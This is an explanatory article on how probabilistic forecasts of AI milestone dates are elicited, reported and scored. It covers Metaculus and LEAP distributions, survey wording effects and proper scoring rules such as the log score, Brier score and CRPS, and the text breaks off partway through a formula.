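# Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts of AI Timelines: Scoring Rules, Distributions, Selective Reporting and Aggregation

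## What is a probabilistic forecast of an AI date, and what makes a score fair?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, or of how far it will have progressed by a stated date. Careful forecasters give it as a probability distribution, which spreads their probability over all the years in which the event might happen. Forecasting websites, markets and research institutes collect and combine these distributions. Once they know the outcome, they can grade the forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probabilistic forecast and an outcome into a number.

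Two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting platform open to anyone, serve well as an example. One concerns the date on which the first "weakly general" AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The other concerns the first "general" AI system, for which Metaculus sets harder conditions. In July 2026 about 1,800 people had forecast the weakly general question and about 1,900 the general one, and their combined forecasts looked like this:

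| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% quantile | 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 |
| Median (50% quantile) | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| 75% quantile | 1 November 2029 | October 2036 |
| Average density, 25% quantile to median | 0.26 per year | 0.10 per year |
| Average density, median to 75% quantile | 0.12 per year | 0.04 per year |

### Reading the distribution

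A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the forecast probability lies. The 25% quantile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so the crowd gave a one-in-four chance that the system would arrive by then. The median splits the probability in half. Metaculus prints the middle range, which runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile, in brackets after the median. A quarter of the probability falls on each side of this range.

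A forecast also gives a cumulative probability for any date, which is the probability that the event happens before then. For 1 November 2029, it was 75% for weakly general AI and between 25% and 50% for general AI. The cumulative probability never falls as the date moves later, and it stays below 100% if the forecaster allows that the event may never happen.

Density is the steepness of that rising curve, in probability per year. The density rows in the table come from dividing 25% by the number of years between neighbouring quantiles. A density is not a probability and can be larger than 1. For example, a forecaster who puts all their probability on a single month has a density of about 12 per year there. Some scoring rules depend only on the density at the date the event happened.

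Both forecasts are skewed toward later dates. For weakly general AI, the median is eleven months after the 25% quantile, and the 75% quantile is twenty-six months after the median. A forecast can't include dates already past, but there is no limit on how late the system could arrive. Metaculus handles very late dates by giving each question a range. Forecasters draw a curve within the range and state only a total probability outside it. In September 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 2.2% of its probability beyond 2200, the upper end of the range. That 2.2% covers both a system that arrives in 2210 and one that never arrives. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put 1.7% beyond December 2199, the upper end of that question's range.

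### Who collects these forecasts

Metaculus ranks its users by score and runs tournaments with prizes. Good Judgment Open is a similar public site, run by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a series of research tournaments whose best performers became known as superforecasters. On a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Manifold's *AGI When?* is a play-money market on the year in which an AI system will exist that can pass a demanding Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Expert panels are closed groups that a research institute surveys at intervals. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

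Comparisons between these places depend on which single number each one displays. Manifold shows an "expected" year, which is the mean of the distribution, whereas Metaculus shows the median. The two can be far apart when the distribution has a long right tail. If those forecasters had moved the 2.2% of probability beyond 2200 to just after the median, in 2027, the median would not have changed, but the mean would have been almost four years earlier. Moving 2.2% of the probability by 173 years shifts the mean by 3.8 years.

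### What counts as the event

A date forecast is only as definite as the event it refers to. Resolution criteria are the written conditions under which the platform will officially decide that the event has happened, and that decision is called the resolution. The criteria for both Metaculus questions include a Turing test, and those for the general question also include a complicated manual task. The general question would stay open if a system could do all the world's office work but could not control a robot's hands. It would also stay open if a system could easily be trained to pass as human but no company chose to build and test it. The two medians are forecasts of when a system will meet a list of conditions, and reading them as forecasts of when AI will transform the economy may lead to an error of some years in either direction.

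A forecast cannot be scored against a claim that leaves the event undefined. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The 2026 edition of the annual *State of AI Report* also gives no definition for the last of its predictions, "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that prediction a year from now. Lee also lists the report's own grades for its ten predictions from the year before: two hits, three misses and five "partly right". The usual scoring rules cannot handle "partly right", because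 they require each event to be recorded as having happened or not.

Lee contrasts this with the practice of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. LEAP defines AGI as a system that outdoes the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel's median for that event was 2050. Two months later, Metaculus's median for its own "general" system was November 2030. The twenty-year gap must come partly from different views about the pace of AI and partly from the different definitions, but we can't tell from the medians alone how much each contributes. Exact criteria can also cause problems. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus constantly trip up their readers by gaming the resolution criteria, so a forecast can end up being about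 the details of their wording.

### Dates and levels

Questions about AI progress can be date questions (when will X happen?) or level questions (what level will Y reach by date Z?). Metaculus runs both. In July 2026, alongside its date questions about AGI, it had a level question on the highest score any system would reach before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The median forecast was 96.5, with a middle range of 94.4 to 98.3. Another level question was about the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, on 31 August 2026.

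For a quantity that never falls, such as the best score so far, the two forms express the same belief. Write Y(z) for the best score reached by date z, and T for the date on which the best score first reaches some threshold y. Then

P(T ≤ z) = P(Y(z) ≥ y),

because the threshold date has come by z exactly when the best score at z is at least y. A forecaster with a full set of beliefs about T for every threshold could fill in the answer to any level question, and the reverse.

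The scores can still differ widely. Suppose the best result on a benchmark climbs from 30% to 90% in six months, and a forecaster expected the same climb to start six months later. On the date question, the forecaster is off by six months, which is a small error for a forecast made years ahead. On a level question with a deadline at the end of the actual climb, the forecaster is off by 60 percentage points. If progress instead stalls for years just below a threshold, a forecast that is off by only a point or two in level can be off by many years in date.

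Level questions and date questions also differ in when they resolve. A level question resolves on a stated day, when someone reads off the value and every forecaster gets a score. A date question may resolve tomorrow or, with a range like that of the AGI questions, in the late twenty-second century. Until then, all anyone knows is that the event has not happened yet, which statisticians call right-censoring.

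Level questions have their own defects. Benchmarks have ceilings, and a middle range of 94.4 to 98.3 out of 100 leaves little room for one forecaster to do better than another. The value can also depend heavily on how the tester runs the test. AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, the successor of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning between requests. A level question with no specified set-up would have had two answers 37 points apart.

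### Right, wrong, calibrated, sharp

In 2023, The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was January 2026. That was about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. The question was still open in July 2026.

The 2023 forecast's median of January 2026 gave even odds that the event would come later, so missing that date does not prove the forecast wrong. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave that outcome a probability of exactly zero. Otherwise, it makes some forecasts look better than others. This outcome counts more against a 2023 forecast that put 95% on a date before February 2026 than against one that put 50% there, though events with a 5% chance do happen. Luck has a large effect in any one case. On a yes-or-no question that ends in yes, a forecast of 99% scores better than one of 80%, even if 80% was the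 better reading of the evidence. For this reason, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns against reading much into scores on individual questions.

The forecast also changes over time, and each version would get a different score when the question resolves. The median for weakly general AI was April 2027 in September 2025, June 2028 at one point in the first half of 2026, and September 2027 in July 2026. Over the last few of those months, the median for general AI moved more than two years earlier, from February 2033 to November 2030.

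A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, which can be checked over many questions. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen, and about half of all outcomes fall within the forecaster's middle 50% ranges. Each AGI question will resolve only once, so evidence about its forecasters' calibration has to come from other questions.

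Sharpness is how narrow a distribution is. The July 2026 forecast for weakly general AI, with a middle range of about three years, was sharper than the one for general AI, with a middle range of eight and a half years. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so anyone can increase it by recklessly narrowing their distribution. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Someone who gives a 17% chance of a six before every roll of a fair die is perfectly calibrated but tells nobody anything new. Someone who could foresee each roll could say 0% or 100% every time and be just as well calibrated and far sharper. A useful forecaster is as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, so a good scoring rule has to reward both.

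### Why the obvious score fails

The simplest scoring rule would give forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. A forecaster who says 80% would score 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. This rule gives higher scores to forecasts nearer the truth, but it has a flaw, which Metaculus illustrates with a die.

A forecaster knows that a fair die has a one in six chance, about 17%, of showing a six. Their score is the probability they gave to what happens. An honest report of 17% scores 0.83 on each of the other five faces and 0.17 on the six, an average of 0.72. A report of 5% scores 0.95 on each of the five faces and 0.05 on the six, an average of 0.80, so the forecaster does better by reporting a number they know is wrong. A report of 30%, which is too high, averages 0.63.

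A line of algebra shows how far the temptation goes. If the forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected payment is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

The average score is a straight line in q. It slopes downwards when p is below one half, so the best report is 0%, and upwards when p is above one half, so the best report is 100%. For the die, a report of 0% scores 0.83 on average, more than any other report.

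A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport, because forecasters get their best expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, when they report those beliefs. Metaculus also requires that honesty be the *only* way to get the best expected score, which makes a rule "strictly proper". Without this requirement, a rule that gave everyone zero would qualify, though it would be useless. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper. In the die example, reporting the true 17% gives the highest, and therefore best, average score of −0.45, compared with −0.54 for a report of 5% and about −0.5 for 30%.

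An improper rule would do more damage on a date question, because it could distort a whole curve. Suppose a platform applied the simple rule at every date, scoring the probability that the event had happened by then as a separate yes-or-no question. A forecaster who shared the crowd's July 2026 forecast for weakly general AI would report 0% for every date before the median and 100% for every date after it. The forecast's three-year middle range would shrink to a single day, 3 September 2027. Scoring by the density at the actual date would be no better. Someone who believes in a 50% chance of 2028, 30% of 2029 and 20% of 2030 expects a score of 0.38 from reporting those probabilities (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) but 0.50 from putting everything on 2028. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the density, which gives the honest curve the best expected score.

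## How should a timeline distribution be asked for and reported?

On Metaculus, forecasters draw the whole curve. Surveys of researchers usually ask for a few numbers, and the people who run the survey build a curve from them afterwards. They can ask either fixed-probability or fixed-year questions. A fixed-probability question asks for the dates by which the event has, for example, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. A fixed-year question asks how likely the event is to have happened within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

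In principle, fixed-year and fixed-probability questions elicit the same belief. If F(t) is the respondent's cumulative probability at date t, the answer to a fixed-year question is F(t) at a chosen t, and the answer to a fixed-probability question is the t at which F(t) reaches a chosen level. A person whose 50% date is 20 years away should answer "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years.

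Someone who sees a 15% chance that the event never happens cannot honestly give a date by which they are 90% sure it will have happened. They can easily give probabilities for fixed years, but those answers give no detail about the years after the last one listed. Drawing a curve avoids both problems if the platform also asks for the probability beyond the end of the range. But it takes more time and some practice, which may be too much to ask of a researcher filling in a long questionnaire.

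### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. A random half of the respondents received fixed-probability questions throughout, and the other half received fixed-year questions.

They also asked about human-level AI in two ways. The "tasks" question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The "occupations" question was when it would be possible to build machines that could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

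Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the answers before any processing. The medians were:

| | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

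On the tasks question, the people who gave dates reached 50% at 20 years. The people who gave probabilities for fixed years said 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. After Grace and colleagues turned the answers into curves, the 50% dates were 17 and 34 years away, respectively. The fixed-year wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The wording affects narrower questions too. When the survey asked about automating the job of a retail salesperson, the median fixed-year answer for 2043 was 50%, but only about 15% of the people who gave dates put their 50% date that late. One possible reason is that people infer a range of reasonable answers from the years listed in the question.

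The choice between tasks and occupations mattered even more. With both formats combined, the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 10% dates were much closer, at 2027 and 2037. All three surveys that asked both questions and reported the dates found a gap of more than sixty years between the 50% dates, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations.

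Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after a run of questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Respondents had also just named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and thinking about such a job may well lead people to give a later date in their next answer.

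The name of an event is a poor guide to what respondents were forecasting. Grace and colleagues call the tasks event "high-level machine intelligence". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the same phrase for machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, mistakenly says that the occupations event requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to leave adoption out.

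Articles that give one of the survey's two dates usually leave out the other. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, and seven gave at least one date. Six gave only the tasks date, which is the earlier one, and the seventh gave both. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and released the results in 2026. The title of its report begins *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and then sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

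### From three answers to a curve

A respondent who gives three pairs of years and probabilities provides three points on a cumulative probability curve. Whoever fits the curve determines its shape between and beyond those points. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible right-skewed curve, to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. Respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers.

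A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters. It can pass through any two of the points but usually not all three, so the fitting program looks for the closest match. It did this by minimising

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where the p's are the respondent's probabilities and the q's are the curve's probabilities at the same dates. This formula treats a miss of five percentage points the same way everywhere, although moving from 50% to 55% is a small change of mind and moving from 94% to 99% is a large one. In one case that Adamczewski found, the respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The respondent's 10% chance of a later date had shrunk to 0.02%.

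Adamczewski tried a different formula, which penalises such errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and also tried curves that pass exactly through all three points. Neither made much difference to the combined result, because most of the original fits were acceptable. But the fit would matter much more to anyone scoring respondents individually. If the event came 200 years from now, the respondent in this example would get a very poor log score for a belief they never stated.

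Adamczewski also recommends publishing a single result that combines tasks and occupations, since readers will otherwise choose whichever date suits them. That combination, which also uses a different way of averaging, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. If there is only room for one sentence, Adamczewski would give the 20% and 80% dates without the median, so that readers see a range.

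The advice about two dates is sound. A forecast meant for scoring should keep the questions about tasks and occupations separate, although combining them makes sense for a newspaper summary. If machines can one day do every task and people still dispute whether they can do every occupation, nobody will be able to say whether the combined event has happened.

### LEAP's questions and quantiles

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel the Forecasting Research Institute built to collect forecasts that can be checked later. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. The surveys have been monthly since June 2025. In the first three, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey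 and wrote out their reasons.

When the answer is a quantity, panelists usually give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. For example, the median expert's 50% quantile for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030 was 18%, and the 25% quantile was 9%.

Many of the questions specify a data source or a cut-off. The question on private investment in AI uses a data series from Our World in Data. A question on drug discovery asks what share of sales of recently approved US drugs comes from drugs that researchers found with AI methods available after 2022. Background figures in a question can also affect the answers. LEAP told panelists that AI was then assisting 2% of work hours, but a later version of the paper behind that figure put it between 1.6% and 6.6%. Panelists might have given higher forecasts if they had seen a higher starting figure.

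LEAP handles "never" better than most surveys. In April and May 2026 it first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's answers are an 80% chance, and then quantiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. So the panel's median of 2050, often set beside Metaculus's median for AGI, applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying through by 80% gives:

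| | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is therefore between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years. This is approximate because it combines medians taken over different people's answers, but the seven-year difference is large enough to matter in any comparison with Metaculus.

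### What three quantiles leave out

The 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles don't show how the outer half of the probability is spread. Suppose two forecasters both give quartiles of 2029, 2032 and 2037. One spreads the last 25% evenly over the ten years after 2037, a density of 0.025 per year. The other puts 20% on "never" and spreads 5% evenly over those ten years, a density of 0.005 per year. If the event happens in 2042, the first forecaster's log score is better by ln 5, or about 1.6, because their density at that date is five times as high.

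The early tail is just as unclear. LEAP's figures imply a 20% chance that its panelists will agree by 2039 that AGI has arrived, but they don't show how much of that probability falls before 2030. The years before 2030 are where the panel disagrees most with people who expect AGI very soon, and they matter most to anyone deciding what to do next year.

Asking for an early quantile, such as the 5% date, helps because it can be tested sooner than the median. In an earlier survey, LEAP asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Events within two years could count against the 5% date, but it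 would take longer to discredit the 2032 median.

People find small probabilities hard to state, however, and their answers can change enormously with the format. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical post about LEAP, describes the institute's 2023 survey on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. The examples may account for some of that difference, but anyone who asks for a 1% or 5% quantile should still test more than one wording.

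### Mode, median and mean

Like the two Metaculus forecasts, most distributions for AI dates have a long right tail. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says this is partly because growth in computing power and the number of human researchers will probably slow over time, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed spreads over more years.

With such a tail, "the forecast year" can mean the median, the mean or the mode, which is the date at which the density is highest. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster thinks about how long a milestone will take, and that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This is a lognormal distribution. If the median wait is m years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the mode is m·exp(−σ²) and the mean is m·exp(σ²/2). With m = 8 and σ = 1:

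| | Wait in years | Date | Chance that the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.9 | December 2029 | 16% |
| Median | 8.0 | January 2035 | 50% |
| Mean | 13.2 | March 2040 | 69% |

Someone with a single set of beliefs could truthfully give 2029, 2035 or 2040 as their headline year. Even the twelve months around the "most likely" date have only about an 8% chance, because the density at the mode is about 0.08 per year.

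The far tail matters most for the mean, which becomes infinite if the forecaster gives even a 1% chance to "never". Averages over respondents are also sensitive to extreme answers. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer for the 90% date on the tasks question was 50 years away, while the mean was about 457,000 years.

### AI 2027: a scenario read as a median

Confusing a mode with a median caused a long argument over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own coding and then build superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took 2027 as the authors' median. The usual explanation is that the scenario followed a modal path, in which the most likely thing happens at each step, and that the authors' medians were later.

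Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gives a more complicated account in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland says the 2027 timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Another author, whose median was in the early 2030s, put the scenario at about the 20% quantile of their own distribution.

A scenario in which every step goes as expected will usually give too early an end date, even if each step is realistic. Suppose a scenario has five stages, and each has an 80% chance of going as written and a 20% chance of a two-year delay. The path with no delays is the single most likely one, with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. But the chance of at least one delay is 67%, and the median total delay is two years. A reader who takes the scenario's end date as the median will be two years too early.

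Lifland and Kokotajlo have since begun to check their scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports a preliminary count from July 2026, in which progress on the measurable predictions was about 75% of the scenario's pace.

### The November 2026 update

The same group now publishes regular forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. At this harder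 milestone, a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Less than three months later, in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. In August, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

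They could report how surprised they were by the new evidence only because they had a whole distribution from August to compare it with. To get new dates, they kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. This gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves some caution because it depends on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and they say their search for what went wrong with the model is still preliminary.

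All of these dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post the authors call for a pause. A forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown would be later. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of an event by a certain date without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 25% chance that a slowdown happens. The overall probability is

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475,

so an event that was more likely than not under the condition is slightly less likely than not overall.

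The condition also complicates scoring. If governments slowed AI development in mid-2027, the forecast for the end of the year would become void. But the AI researcher might already have arrived in March. If scorers counted that as a success and voided the forecast whenever the slowdown came first, they would keep the early hits and discard many of the misses. The forecasters need to say beforehand what counts as a slowdown and what happens to the forecast in each case. A range such as 35–65% also has to become a single probability for each author. If the event happens, the Brier score would be 0.42 for a forecast of 35% and 0.12 for a forecast of 65%.

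### What to write down

A forecaster has to record a few things when making a forecast so that a stranger can score it years later. The table lists them for the lognormal example above, except that the forecaster now gives a 10% chance that the event never happens.

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Date of the forecast | 1 January 2027 |
| Event | An AI system scores at least 90% on a named benchmark, run with the standard software, according to the benchmark's maintainers |
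| 5%, 10% and 25% quantiles | 2028, 2029, 2031 |
| Median | 2036 |
| 75% and 85% quantiles | 2048, 2066 |
| Never | 10% |
| Conditions | None; the forecast includes the chance of a pause |

The 10% for "never" moves the median from the start of 2035 to early 2036. It also leaves the forecast with no 90% quantile, because the cumulative probability approaches 90% without reaching it. A form that requires a 90% date would force this forecaster to invent one. Where possible, the forecaster should also separate "after the end of the range" from "never", which Metaculus combines.

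The date of a forecast matters because opinions change quickly. Anyone who quotes Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman AI researcher needs to say whether it is from August or November. Someone scoring the forecast also needs to know what evidence was available when it was made, since a forecaster in November 2026 had METR's estimate.

### Do precise numbers claim too much?

A table of quantiles can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Few forecasts of advanced AI have resolved, so there is little evidence on whether the people making them are calibrated. Sarma and colleagues make this point, and add that question wording alone can shift estimates for the same event by 10 to 15 years. They recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, and warn against building plans around a single date. Language models drafted most of their report under researchers' direction and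 review, but the AI Impacts data support its claim about wording.

A distribution can express a great deal of ignorance. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% quantiles for artificial superintelligence were 2027 and 2195. Readers are unlikely to mistake a range of 168 years for a claim to know the date. Nobody can score the more modest-sounding statement "superintelligence is probably coming soon", and readers will understand it in different ways. Planners preparing for several scenarios also need some idea of how likely each one is so they can decide how much to spend on it.

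The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the width of the distribution. If changing the question format doubles the time until the 50% date, the spread of answers to one format is too narrow to show what researchers believe. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable". But AI Impacts could measure the problem only because it asked for numbers and assigned the formats at random. The remedy is to publish the results for each wording next to the combined curve, and to round the dates. Adamczewski suggests writing 2050 instead of 2048 and 2100 instead of 2103, which loses nothing of value when asking a different question can move the answer by decades.

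## Which scoring rules judge a whole distribution, and how do they differ?

Several proper scoring rules can grade a distribution of dates once the event has happened, and they can disagree about which forecaster did better. For example, two invented forecasters, D and E, are both sure that an AI milestone will arrive between 1 January 2025 and 1 January 2045. D spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the four years from 2028 through 2031, and E spreads 80% evenly over the four years from 2041 through 2044. Each spreads the other 20% evenly over the remaining 16 years. The milestone arrives on 1 January 2033, one year after D's favoured period ends and eight years before E's begins.

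D and E each have a density of 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 per year in their favoured periods and 0.2 ÷ 16 = 0.0125 per year elsewhere.

### The log score

For a forecast with density f and an event at time y,

log score = ln f(y).

Higher scores are better, although many statisticians add a minus sign so that lower is better. D and E both had a density of 0.0125 on the day of the event, so both score ln 0.0125 = −4.38. A forecaster who spread the probability evenly over all twenty years would have had a density of 0.05 and a score of −3.00, which is better than D's and E's.

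A single log score means little, because it depends on the unit of time. With densities per month, D and E would score −6.87. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the same in any unit. A lead of ln 2, or 0.69, means that the leading forecaster gave twice the density to the day of the event. The flat forecast's lead of 1.39 over D is ln 4, because 0.05 is four times 0.0125. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) also interprets the log score as describing how fast people's wealth grows if they bet all of it across the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign.

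The proof that the log score is proper takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability pᵢ of falling in year i, but reports qᵢ. The expected gain from misreporting is

Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 0.

The inequality holds because ln x is never more than x − 1. The two are equal only at x = 1, so the forecaster's expected loss is positive unless every qᵢ equals pᵢ. This expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). For densities, integrals replace the sums.

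Under D's own beliefs, an honest report has an expected score of 0.8 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.0125 = −2.16. Exaggerating by putting 99% on the favoured period would lower the expected score to −2.59.

### The Brier score and ordered bins

The Brier score is for yes-or-no questions. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

Brier score = (p − o)².

It has no units and runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. A forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. Good Judgment Open uses Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so its scores are twice as large. The rule is proper because someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of

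p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

and only the first term depends on the report. It is smallest when q = p.

A date forecast contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible deadline, so it has a Brier score for each one:

| Has the event happened by 1 January… | Answer | D's probability | D's Brier score | E's probability | E's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | No | 43.75% | 0.191 | 6.25% | 0.004 |
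| 2032 | No | 83.75% | 0.701 | 8.75% | 0.008 |
| 2034 | Yes | 86.25% | 0.019 | 11.25% | 0.788 |
| 2040 | Yes | 93.75% | 0.004 | 18.75% | 0.660 |

E scores better on the first two deadlines and D on the last two, so anyone who chose the deadline after the event could make either look better.

The Brier score can also grade a forecast divided into bins. The simplest version adds up the squared errors from all the bins. With one bin for each of the twenty years, D and E both get 1.14, because both gave 1.25% to 2033 and 20% to each of four wrong years. This version doesn't account for how far those wrong years were from 2033.

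scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a software library, shows the problem with three ordered categories. If the third one happens, a forecaster who put everything on the second gets the same Brier score as one who put everything on the first. The ranked probability score fixes this by comparing cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σ (Fⱼ − Oⱼ)².

Here Fⱼ is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in bin j or earlier, and Oⱼ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. In the guide's example, the forecaster who chose the first category now gets 2 and the one who chose the second gets 1. With the 20 one-year bins, D gets 2.16 and E gets 6.29. The RPS is proper because each term is a Brier score, so an honest report gives the best expected score on every term at once.

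### The CRPS, step by step

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same with every possible deadline instead of twenty. If F(x) is the cumulative probability at date x,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. In a graph, the forecast is a rising curve and the outcome is a step from 0 to 1. The CRPS squares the vertical gap between them at each date and adds up the results. A squared probability has no unit and the sum runs over time, so the CRPS of a date forecast is in years. Lower is better.

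For D and E, the gap changes linearly within each period. If it goes from a to b over L years, that stretch adds L(a² + ab + b²)/3 to the score.

| | Gap at start and end | Contribution in years |
|---|---|---|
| D, 2025 to 2028 | 0 to 0.0375 | 0.001 |
| D, 2028 to 2032 | 0.0375 to 0.8375 | 0.979 |
| D, 2032 to 2033 | 0.8375 to 0.85 | 0.712 |
| D, 2033 to 2045 | 0.15 to 0 | 0.090 |
| D, total | | 1.78 |
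| E, 2025 to 2033 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.027 |
| E, 2033 to 2041 | 0.9 to 0.8 | 5.787 |
| E, 2041 to 2045 | 0.8 to 0 | 0.853 |
| E, total | | 6.67 |

Most of E's score comes from the eight years after the event, when E still gave an 80–90% chance that it hadn't happened.

A different formula gives the same totals and is easier to picture:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

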